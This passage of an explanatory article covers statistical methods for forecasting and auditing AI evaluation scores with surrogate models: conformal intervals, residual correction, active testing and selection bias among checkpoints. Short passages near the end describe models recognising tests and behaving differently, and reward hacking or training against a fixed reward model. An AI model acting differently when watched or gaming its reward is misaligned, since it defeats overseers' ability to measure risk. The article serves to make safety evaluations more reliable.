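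Zeng and Papailiopoulos then used conformal prediction to turn the risk scores into intervals. They divided the size of each past error by its risk score and took the 90th percentile of these ratios. They then multiplied that percentile by the new prediction's risk score to get the half-width of its interval. If the 90th percentile is 3, for example, a prediction with a risk score of 2 gets an interval of ±6 points, and one with a risk score of 6 gets ±18.

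The table shows the resulting interval widths in percentage points.

| Information used | 80% interval | 90% interval | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement only | 19.4 | 27.4 | 36.4 |
| Data support only | 20.4 | 29.2 | 38.8 |
| Both | 19.6 | 27.0 | 35.4 |

Combining the two kinds of information made the 90% and 95% intervals slightly narrower than using disagreement alone, and the 80% intervals slightly wider. Even the combined 90% intervals are wide compared with the median error, because they have to cover occasional large errors. An interval 27 points wide centred on a forecast of 10% would reach 23.5%, so it couldn't rule out a score above the 20% threshold in the invented example.

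The intervals are even wider for a benchmark with few known model scores. In an experiment on 23 benchmarks, the median width of an 80% interval was 32.3 points with five known scores, 25.3 with ten and 23.0 with 20. In each case, close to 80% of the intervals contained the real score, so the widths were about right for those data.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos checked the intervals on randomly hidden scores, not on later releases. Most of the hidden scores belonged to models with other scores in the table, and newer models were often in the table too. The intervals may therefore contain fewer than 90% of the scores of a new frontier model. The researchers describe the reliability estimate as a practical add-on and say that better-grounded measures of uncertainty are still needed.

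*Towards a Reliable and Practical Eval Pipeline* (2026) uses a similar conformal method and tests whether the intervals widen for unfamiliar inputs. The researchers described each input by a list of yes-or-no features and created artificial inputs by reversing 20%, 40% or 60% of the features. The intervals were wider for inputs with more reversed features, as they should be, but this doesn't show that they widen enough. To check that, an evaluator would need real results for inputs equally far from the training data.

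### Why agreement can be misleading

Disagreement among predictors is a useful warning, but agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. All 15 of BenchPress's predictors learn from the same table of scores. Twelve fill it in by assuming that a few factors explain the scores, and the other three average the scores of similar models. If a new model has a skill that no model in the table had, all 15 may underestimate its scores by about the same amount.

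Suppose each predictor's error has a standard deviation of *σ*, and any two errors have a correlation of *ρ*. The predictions will typically differ from one another with a standard deviation of *σ*√(1 − *ρ*). But the average of *k* predictions has an error with a standard deviation of

*σ*√(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*k*).

Suppose 15 predictors each have an error with a standard deviation of *σ* = 5 points, and the correlation between any two errors is *ρ* = 0.8. The standard deviation among their predictions is then only 2.2 points, while the error of their average has a standard deviation of 4.5 points. Adding more predictors of the same kind would barely reduce that error.

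Training on past errors, as BenchPress does with its reliability network, partly solves this problem because the network can learn that a small disagreement often goes with a larger error. But a new model may have a larger shared error than any of the past models the network was trained on. A predictor that uses different evidence, such as a random sample of real runs, is a better check than another method applied to the same table.

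### Adding up the sources of error

An evaluator with few past releases can't rely on a backtest alone, and a long record may not cover what is new about the next model. It helps to consider each source of error separately. The table shows which parts the evaluator can estimate from data and which need a stated judgement.

| Source of error | What data can show | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
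| Sampling noise | How much scores vary between repeated runs | Very little |
| Fitted parameters | How much predictions change when the evaluator refits the curve on different samples of past models | Whether past models are representative |
| Wrong functional form | How far apart the curves are that fit past data about equally well | Which curves are plausible beyond the data |
| Differences in elicitation | How one model's score changes with different tools, prompts or token limits | How much future users will improve on the test set-up |
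| Changes in the models | How large the errors were after earlier changes in training | Whether the next change will have a larger or different effect |

Sampling noise is usually the easiest error to calculate. In the invented test of 1,000 tasks, if a model's average success rate is 10%, its measured rate would vary between runs with a standard error of at most 0.95 percentage points. More tasks or attempts would reduce sampling noise, but not the other errors.

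Uncertainty in the fitted parameters matters more when there are few models. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) accounts for this uncertainty by drawing many plausible sets of parameters and making a prediction with each. It also varies the estimated ability of the new model's family, since models in a family may all be better or worse than expected for their size. For example, the method can use results from Qwen2 models with fewer than 8 billion parameters to give an interval for another model in the family. Earlier studies gave only single predictions, according to the paper. The intervals still depend on the assumed form of the scaling law.

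Fitting several forms of curve shows how much the prediction depends on the form chosen. In the hypothetical comparison of a programming benchmark and a hacking test, the straight line and the logistic curve differed by about 12.5 points for a model beyond the fitted range, so the evaluator should allow for an error of at least that size.

Elicitation can cause errors of similar size. Amin lists two results for GPT-5.4 that have the same programming score but used different amounts of computation to answer. The model's science score was 84.2% at the standard setting and 92.0% at the highest, a difference of 7.8 points with no change to the model. A developer can measure this kind of gap on an existing model but can only guess how much better users will become at eliciting the next one.

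The effects of changes in the models themselves are the hardest to estimate. A new training method may produce a sudden gain, or a model may recognise more of its tests and behave differently in them. Past errors reflect only earlier changes, so they can't set a limit on the effect of a change that has never happened before.

To combine independent random errors, the evaluator adds their variances. For example, standard deviations of 1 point for sampling noise, 3 for the fitted parameters and 4 for unexplained differences between models give a combined standard deviation of √(1 + 9 + 16), or about 5.1 points. Errors with a known direction don't cancel this way, so if better tools are likely to raise the score by 6 points, the evaluator should add 6 points to the forecast itself. Roberts and colleagues warn that using a surrogate without allowing for its imperfections can make conclusions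 biased and overconfident.

Backtested errors already include all five sources, to the extent that they affected past releases. Adding the full amount for each source to a conformal limit would count those effects twice, so the evaluator should add only effects that past releases did not have. If the invented company tests the target model with a better scaffold that it expects to add 3 points, and none of the nine past releases had a comparable improvement, the 90% limit rises from 21% to 24%. The company should record the 3 points and its reason for adding them before the full evaluation, so that it can later compare its judgement with the result.

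## Using real runs to correct and audit the surrogate

The backtest left the invented company with an upper limit of 21% on a score that has to stay below 20%, and a longer record of releases would take years to build. The company can learn more, and sooner, by running part of the test on the target model. Those runs measure the surrogate's error on that model, and the company can use them to correct the forecast.

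### Adding the average residual

Suppose the surrogate gives each of *N* tasks a predicted chance of success *f*, and the real result *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The difference *y* − *f* is the task's residual, which is the signed error for a single task. For any surrogate,

real score = average *f* over all tasks + average residual over all tasks.

The evaluator can compute the first average exactly, because predictions are cheap. The second needs real runs, but a random sample of *n* tasks is enough to estimate it:

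estimate = average *f* over all tasks + average residual on the sample.

According to *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* (2026), researchers in three fields invented this correction independently. Survey statisticians call it the difference estimator, and machine-learning researchers call it prediction-powered inference. The version from causal inference is the weighted estimator that Zhang and colleagues adapted for benchmark prediction.

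The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over all the samples the evaluator might have drawn equals the real score. This is true no matter how poor the surrogate is, because the average residual of a random sample is an unbiased estimate of the average residual of the whole test. Suppose a useless surrogate gives the target model a 50% chance of passing each task. If the model passes 14% of the sampled tasks, the average residual is −36 points and the estimate is 50 − 36 = 14%, which is the sample's own pass rate.

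A good surrogate makes the estimate more precise. The standard error is *s*/√*n*, where *s* is the standard deviation of the residuals and *n* is the number of real runs. With the useless surrogate, the residuals vary exactly as much as the results do, so the standard error is no smaller than it would be without a surrogate. If the surrogate's predictions separate easy tasks from hard ones, the residuals vary less and the same number of runs gives a smaller standard error.

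The evaluator has to finalize the surrogate before seeing the sampled results. A surrogate tuned on the 100 sampled tasks would have smaller residuals on those tasks than on the other 900, so the correction would be too small. If the surrogate needs tuning, the evaluator can tune it on half of the runs and use the other half for the correction.

### The end of the invented example

The invented company's surrogate predicts an average chance of 10% across the 1,000 cyber tasks. The company runs the target model on 100 tasks chosen at random. The residuals average +4 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points.

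1. **Estimate.** The corrected score is 10 + 4 = 14%.
2. **Standard error.** This is 0.30/√100 = 0.03, or 3 points.
3. **Upper limit.** The one-sided 95% limit is 14 + 1.645 × 3, or about 18.9%.

The limit is below the 20% threshold, so a company that can accept a 5% chance of a miss under the skip rule can stop here. At $10 a run, it has spent $1,000 instead of $10,000. The surrogate's forecast was 4 points too low, which the company couldn't have known without the real runs.

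If the company can accept only a 0.1% chance, it needs a 99.9% limit below 20%. The multiplier rises from 1.645 to 3.09, so the standard error must be at most 6/3.09, or 1.94 points. With the same average and spread, that takes about 239 runs.

The surrogate explains only a quarter of the variation here, so it reduces the number of runs needed by only a quarter. Without it, pass-or-fail results with an average of 14% have a standard deviation of √(0.14 × 0.86), or 0.347, and bringing the 99.9% limit down to the threshold takes about 319 runs. If the surrogate explained three-quarters of the variation, about 80 runs would be enough. At 100 runs, the plain average, without the surrogate, has a 95% limit of 19.7%, which is also below the threshold.

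All these figures use two approximations. One is to ignore the size of the pool, which is cautious because it overstates the standard error. The 100 runs give real results for a tenth of the tasks, so the standard error for the score on all 1,000 should be multiplied by √0.9. This lowers the 95% limit to 18.7% and the number of runs needed for the 99.9% limit to about 193, or 242 without the surrogate.

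The normal approximation is less cautious because it assumes that the average residual follows a bell curve, and with only about 14 successes the distribution is lopsided. For the plain average, with 14 successes in 100 runs, an exact calculation gives a 95% limit of about 21%, compared with 19.7% from the approximation. A similar adjustment would put the corrected limit at about 20%, which is the threshold. Planning for 150 runs from the start would be safer, since the same averages would then give a limit of 18.0%.

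### When the correction gains little

The correction can also make the estimate worse if the surrogate's predictions are too extreme. Suppose a surrogate predicts pass or fail for each task instead of giving a probability. It predicts a pass on 10% of the tasks, the model passes 14%, and the correlation between predictions and results is 0.4. The residuals then have a standard deviation of 0.356, slightly more than the 0.347 of the results themselves, so the evaluator would do better to ignore the surrogate.

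The remedy is to multiply each prediction by a coefficient *λ* before subtracting it, and to multiply the average prediction by *λ* too. In this example, *λ* = ½ reduces the standard deviation to 0.318. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) shows that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed *λ*. When predictions and results vary by about the same amount, *λ* = 1 helps only if their correlation is above 0.5, while *λ* = ½ helps if it is above 0.25.

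An evaluator can also estimate *λ* from the sample. *No Free Lunch* (2025) finds that, for normally distributed results, the correction then beats the plain average only above a minimum sample size, which depends on the correlation. If the correlation is zero, the correction is worse at every sample size. With only a few dozen runs, it makes sense to choose *λ* in advance from the surrogate's record on earlier models.

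For rare misbehaviour, a random sample of this size is too small, and evaluators need methods like importance sampling, which make failures more common and then correct for the change. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, looked at how safety training changed a model's token probabilities and pushed the model in the opposite direction so that it failed more often. They then corrected for this to estimate the original model's failure rate. With up to about 1,000 graded runs, they estimated rates as low as one in 100,000 for versions of an 8-billion-parameter model, where direct sampling can take hundreds of thousands of runs.

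### Stopping as soon as the answer is clear

The company might prefer to check the limit after every run and stop once it drops below 20%, instead of fixing the number of runs in advance. An ordinary interval's guarantee doesn't hold under this rule. Each run gives a model whose real score is exactly 20% another chance to pass, so the probability that it passes at some point is well above 5%. The same problem arises if the company makes 100 runs, finds the limit too close to 20% and adds 50 more.

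*CELEUS* (2026) presents a method that allows early stopping. It works on a fixed pool of test items in rounds:

1. The evaluator gives each remaining item a probability of being the next one. Items on which the prediction is likely to be far off get a higher probability.
2. The evaluator draws an item and obtains its real result.
3. The evaluator calculates a fresh estimate of the whole pool's score. It uses real results for the items drawn in earlier rounds and predictions for the rest, and adds the new item's residual divided by *N* × *q*, where *q* is the probability with which the evaluator drew the item.
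4. The evaluator updates the interval and stops if it is narrow enough.

Dividing by *q* undoes the bias from unequal sampling. In the first round on a pool of 1,000 items, an item with the average probability of 1/1,000 contributes its full residual. An item with four times that probability contributes a quarter of its residual, because the evaluator is four times as likely to draw it. Each round's estimate is therefore unbiased, given the earlier rounds.

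The interval comes from a kind of betting game called an e-process. For each possible score *v*, a hypothetical gambler starts with $1 and bets each round that the real score differs from *v*. If *v* is the real score, the bets are fair, and the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. The evaluator rules out a score once the gambler betting against it reaches $20, and the interval contains the remaining scores. Because the 1-in-20 limit covers the whole game, the evaluator can check the interval after every round and stop at any time.

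An earlier method, Cer-Eval, regroups the items as results come in and uses the same results to build its interval. In a simulated test of 95% intervals, its final interval missed the real score in 16.1% of cases, compared with 2.1% for the e-process method.

The main experiments used three language benchmarks and six pairs of a small surrogate and a larger target. The evaluator stopped when a 95% interval was 5 percentage points wide. The table gives the median number of items that needed a real result. The baseline also used an e-process, but it sampled items at random and had no surrogate.

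| Benchmark | Items in the pool | Baseline | New method, no surrogate | New method in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 68,221 | 6,889 | 3,844 | 3,156 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 115,700 | 8,144 | 5,110 | 3,242 |
| AG News (news topics) | 127,600 | 15,336 | 8,298 | 5,840 |

The full method in *CELEUS* needed 54 to 62% fewer items than the baseline. *CELEUS* attributes a further saving of 10 to 23% to the surrogate models, which had only 7 or 8 billion parameters. That 10 to 23% matches the difference in percentage points between the savings with and without a surrogate. Compared with the version without a surrogate, the full method needed 18% fewer items on SST-2, 37% fewer on MMLU and 30% fewer on AG News, and part of that reduction came from unequal sampling.

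A separate experiment varied the quality of the predictions and the sampling independently. On SST-2, predictions with 80% less squared error cut the number of items needed under random sampling from 16,854 to 2,718, while ideal sampling with the poorer predictions cut it only to 8,060. The gap was smaller on MMLU, where better predictions cut the number from 7,348 to 1,678 and ideal sampling cut it to 2,434. An evaluator with time to improve only one should probably improve the predictions.

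These intervals also include the uncertainty from treating the pool as a sample of a wider population of questions. For a pool of 1,000 tasks, that uncertainty alone would be about ±4.7 points, and more runs on the same tasks wouldn't reduce it. The invented company can leave it out because its threshold applies to the score on those particular tasks.

### When running the target is the expensive part

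The main experiments reduce the amount of grading, but not the number of runs of the target model. The predicted chance of an error on each question was based on how evenly the target spread its probability over the possible answers. Sampling also depended on whether the small model and the target chose different answers. Both measures require the target's output on every question in the pool before the first round.

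This method suits a test in which the model answers quickly but a biologist has to read every answer. It doesn't suit the hypothetical company's test, in which each run costs $10 and a program checks the result almost for free. By the time the company had the target's output on all 1,000 tasks, it would have finished the full evaluation.

When running the target model takes most of the resources, both the predictions and the sampling probabilities have to come from the surrogate or from earlier models. The estimate is still unbiased, provided the evaluator sets each probability before the run and uses it in the correction. One experiment in *CELEUS* used this approach to estimate the toxicity of a 72-billion-parameter model's replies to 99,442 prompts. A 7-billion-parameter model replied to the same prompts, and the evaluator was more likely to sample those where its reply had a toxicity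 score close to one half. This method needed a median of 529 target replies, 29% fewer than the baseline's 745.5, but the saving may be overstated because the researchers tuned one setting on the same prompts.

For pass-or-fail tasks, the natural rule is to sample each task in proportion to √(*f*(1 − *f*)), the standard deviation of its result if the predicted chance *f* is right. Suppose a surrogate gives 400 tasks a 2% chance and another 100 tasks a 42% chance. Each of the 100 is then 3.5 times as likely to be run as each of the 400, and the variance of the estimate is about 31% lower than with uniform random sampling.

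But suppose the model passes 7% of the tasks that the surrogate predicted it would almost certainly fail. The estimate is still unbiased, but successes on those tasks are sampled rarely and weighted heavily, so almost all of the advantage over random sampling disappears. A dangerous new skill would show up in this way. Giving every task a minimum sampling probability limits the loss. The main experiments did this by spreading 40% of the probability evenly over the remaining tasks.

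Active testing, an older approach, uses a surrogate to choose which items to test but not to fill in the results. The evaluator weights the real results to correct for the unequal sampling, so a poor surrogate makes the estimate noisier but not biased. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) reduced the computation this takes by giving a small model a few labelled examples in its prompt and then leaving it fixed. The estimation error was typically 25 to 50% lower than with random sampling.

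Standard active testing also needs the target's predictions on the whole pool, but Berrada and colleagues found that the surrogate's uncertainty was a good substitute. They also tried the case closest to a safety test, where the correct answers are known and only running the target takes a lot of compute. Choosing questions that the surrogate got badly wrong beat random sampling on three of four datasets and roughly matched it on the fourth.

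| Method | Use of the surrogate | Target outputs needed on every item? | Guarantee if the evaluator stops early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random runs with residual correction | Predicts results | No | No |
| Standard active testing | Chooses items | Yes | No |
| Active testing by surrogate uncertainty | Chooses items | No | No |
| CELEUS, main experiments | Helps choose items | Yes | Yes |
| CELEUS, toxicity experiment | Predicts results and chooses items | No | Yes |

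Methods that seek out surprising items also find broken ones. In one of Berrada and colleagues' experiments, active testing did badly because many items were mislabelled, including 75% of the 45 items on which the target model's loss was highest. In an agent test, a faulty task or a reward hack could have the same effect, so someone should read the runs that get the largest weights.

For a test of around 1,000 tasks, a plain random sample with the residual correction is probably the best method to try first. Its error is easy to calculate, and most of the evidence that the more elaborate methods work comes from pools of thousands of short questions.

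### Choosing the checkpoint that looks safest

So far, we have assumed that the target model is fixed in advance. Developers also use surrogates to choose between models, for example by scoring ten checkpoints and releasing the one with the lowest predicted rate of misbehaviour. Choosing a model this way makes the forecast for it less reliable.

Ma and Zhao studied this effect in design problems, where a surrogate screens many candidates and picks the most promising. In *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (2026), they proved several results and checked them on three tasks for which they knew every true value. Two involved choosing settings for a machine-learning model, and the third, choosing among 15,625 neural network designs.

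Their starting point is that a very accurate surrogate can make the worst possible choice. Suppose there are 10,000 candidates, half worth 1 and half worth 0. The surrogate predicts every value correctly except for one candidate worth 0, which it values at 2. It explains 99.8% of the variation (*R*² = 0.998), but it selects that candidate because its predicted value is the highest.

Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest forecast also favours large underestimates, even when the surrogate's errors average zero. Suppose ten checkpoints all misbehave in 15% of runs, and the surrogate's errors are independent, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 4 points. The lowest of the ten forecasts will average about 8.8%, so the chosen checkpoint's true rate will typically be about 6 points higher than its forecast. With 100 checkpoints, the lowest forecast averages about 5%. Ma and Zhao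 call this effect a selection tax. For *N* candidates and errors with standard deviation *σ*, they prove that the average tax is at most 2*σ*√(ln *N*) under a fairly general assumption about the errors. This bound rises quickly over the first few candidates and slowly after that.

A surrogate's overall correlation with the real results is a poor measure of how well it chooses between candidates. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had a language model score four candidate replies to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores, but picking the reply it scored highest captured only 21% of the improvement possible with perfect choices. Most of the correlation came from prompts on which all the replies were good or all were bad. Among replies to the same prompt, the correlation was 0.27, and two-thirds of the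 comparisons were ties. A surrogate for misbehaviour might likewise separate one developer's models from another's but be unable to rank ten checkpoints from one training run.

### Keeping predictions out of the evidence

Ma and Zhao recommend that developers use predictions freely to decide what to test next, but base any conclusion about safety or quality only on real results. They prove that under this rule a bad surrogate can waste runs but can't make the conclusion less reliable than stated. They also construct a case in which a procedure that doesn't follow the rule confirms the wrong candidate every time, without a single real evaluation, because it checks the surrogate's predictions only against the surrogate itself.

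The invented company could make this mistake by adding its 900 untested predictions to its 100 real results. The average would be 10.4%, and treating all 1,000 as observations would give a 95% limit of about 12%. The correct calculation from the same data gives an estimate of 14% and a limit of 18.9%. The residual correction also uses predictions, but it is consistent with the rule because its uncertainty comes entirely from the real runs.

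In one of Ma and Zhao's experiments, a search that relied on a biased surrogate reported a value of 0.43 for its chosen design, when the real value was 0.34. Searches that reported only real results didn't have this gap, even when they used the same surrogate to choose what to try.

### Auditing what the surrogate selects

Auditing a surrogate by checking a random sample of its predictions can miss the errors that affect which candidates are selected. If the surrogate badly overrates 1% of candidates and the evaluator always picks the one with the highest prediction out of 100, the chance of picking an overrated candidate can be as high as 63%.

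The share of overrated candidates among those a surrogate selects can be far lower or higher than the share in a random audit, and the audit can't be used to predict which. Ma and Zhao fitted two surrogates by the same recipe. In random audits, the surrogates overrated 24.7% and 25.2% of candidates. When each was used to choose from 1,000 candidates, one never picked an overrated candidate and the other always did.

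Ma and Zhao propose auditing the surrogate's selections. The auditor draws a fresh pool of candidates, uses the surrogate to select one, evaluates it with a real run, and repeats. About 300 rounds without a failure establish with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of selections are bad, because if 1% were bad, 300 good selections in a row would have only about a 5% chance of occurring. The results of a related audit with only 120 rounds had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with how much value the surrogates' selections lost, while the correlation for *R*² was as low as 0.33.

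A developer who uses a surrogate to decide which models can skip the full evaluation can audit the surrogate by running the full evaluation on a random share of the models it cleared. Testing only the models it flagged would never reveal a dangerous model that it cleared.

A developer who picks one checkpoint out of ten should then make new runs on that checkpoint and base the limit on those runs alone. Reusing the runs that helped select it would reintroduce selection bias. If the checkpoint fails and the developer tests the next one, each attempt is another chance for a dangerous model to pass by luck. With five checkpoints, all exactly at the threshold, and a 95% limit for each, the chance that at least one passes is about 23%. Using a 99% limit for each would keep that chance below 5%.

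Ma and Zhao also prove that a surrogate can't reduce the real testing needed to certify the best item on a fixed list if the items have nothing in common, since each item needs its own real evidence. A developer who wants to claim that a checkpoint is the safest of the ten may therefore have to test all ten. The smaller claim that one checkpoint is below the threshold requires runs on that checkpoint alone.

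The analogy with design problems is loose. Ma and Zhao could draw thousands of pools from a known set of designs, whereas a developer has one series of checkpoints and can't repeat the choice 300 times. Checkpoints from one training run are also closely related, so the surrogate's errors on them are probably correlated. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.8, the selection tax in the example falls from about 6 points to under 3. But the error the checkpoints share remains, and comparing them with one another won't reveal it.

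The real evaluation is also less trustworthy for a language model than for a design. Ma and Zhao obtained their true values by training each candidate design and measuring its accuracy. A language model checkpoint may show little misbehaviour on a test because it recognises the test, and a developer who picks the lowest misbehaviour score from many checkpoints may be selecting for that ability. Real runs of the same test would then also give misleadingly low scores, so the audit needs conditions closer to deployment.

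### Changes that call for a new audit

An audit result applies to one surrogate, one kind of target model and one way of testing. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) shows how quickly such a result can stop being valid. It studies language models that judge whether a coding agent has solved a problem, as a substitute for running the software tests. The main experiment compared 20 pairs of agent versions on 250 problems.

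Correcting a judge's verdicts on a new version of a model with error rates measured on the old version can make the comparison less accurate. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of good solutions and 20% of bad ones from the old version, which actually solves 48% of the problems. The new version solves 50%. The judge still accepts 90% of its good solutions, but its bad solutions are more convincing and the judge accepts 35% of them. The judge's raw verdicts put the new version 8.9 points ahead, when the real lead is 2 points. Correcting with the old error rates increases the apparent lead to 12.7 points.

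In Li's data, this kind of correction raised the average error in comparing two versions from 3.8 points to 19.5. The judges also accepted more of the failed solutions as the agents became more capable. Li therefore recommends checking the current outputs of both versions on the same problems. The judge adds little to such a check, since including its verdicts with real results on 80 problems narrowed the interval by only 5%.

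For the invented company, this means that the +4 points belong to the current model. Adding 4 points to the forecast for the next release, without new runs, would repeat the mistake. These changes all call for a new audit:

- The developer changes the training recipe. A new kind of data or post-training may improve some skills more than the surrogate's inputs reveal.
- The agent gets new tools. A model that can suddenly use a debugger may solve tasks that the surrogate considered hopeless.
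- The evaluator improves the elicitation, for example with a better scaffold or a higher token limit.
- The number of attempts changes. Extra attempts bring the largest relative increases on the tasks that the surrogate rated hardest.
- The developer starts to use the surrogate's score as a training target.

Refitting the surrogate also calls for a new audit, since Ma and Zhao's two nearly identical fits behaved in opposite ways. The new audit can be small. When Ma and Zhao changed the dataset used to evaluate the neural network designs, a new audit of 120 real evaluations gave a valid guarantee in all 24 cases they tried.

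Training on the surrogate's score is the most serious of these changes because it rewards anything that lowers the predicted danger, whether or not the real danger falls. Li cites a 2023 study by Gao and colleagues in which training against a fixed reward model, a surrogate for human approval, eventually lowered real quality while predicted quality kept rising. More predictions from the same surrogate can't detect this, so the developer needs real runs, with a test that wasn't used in training.
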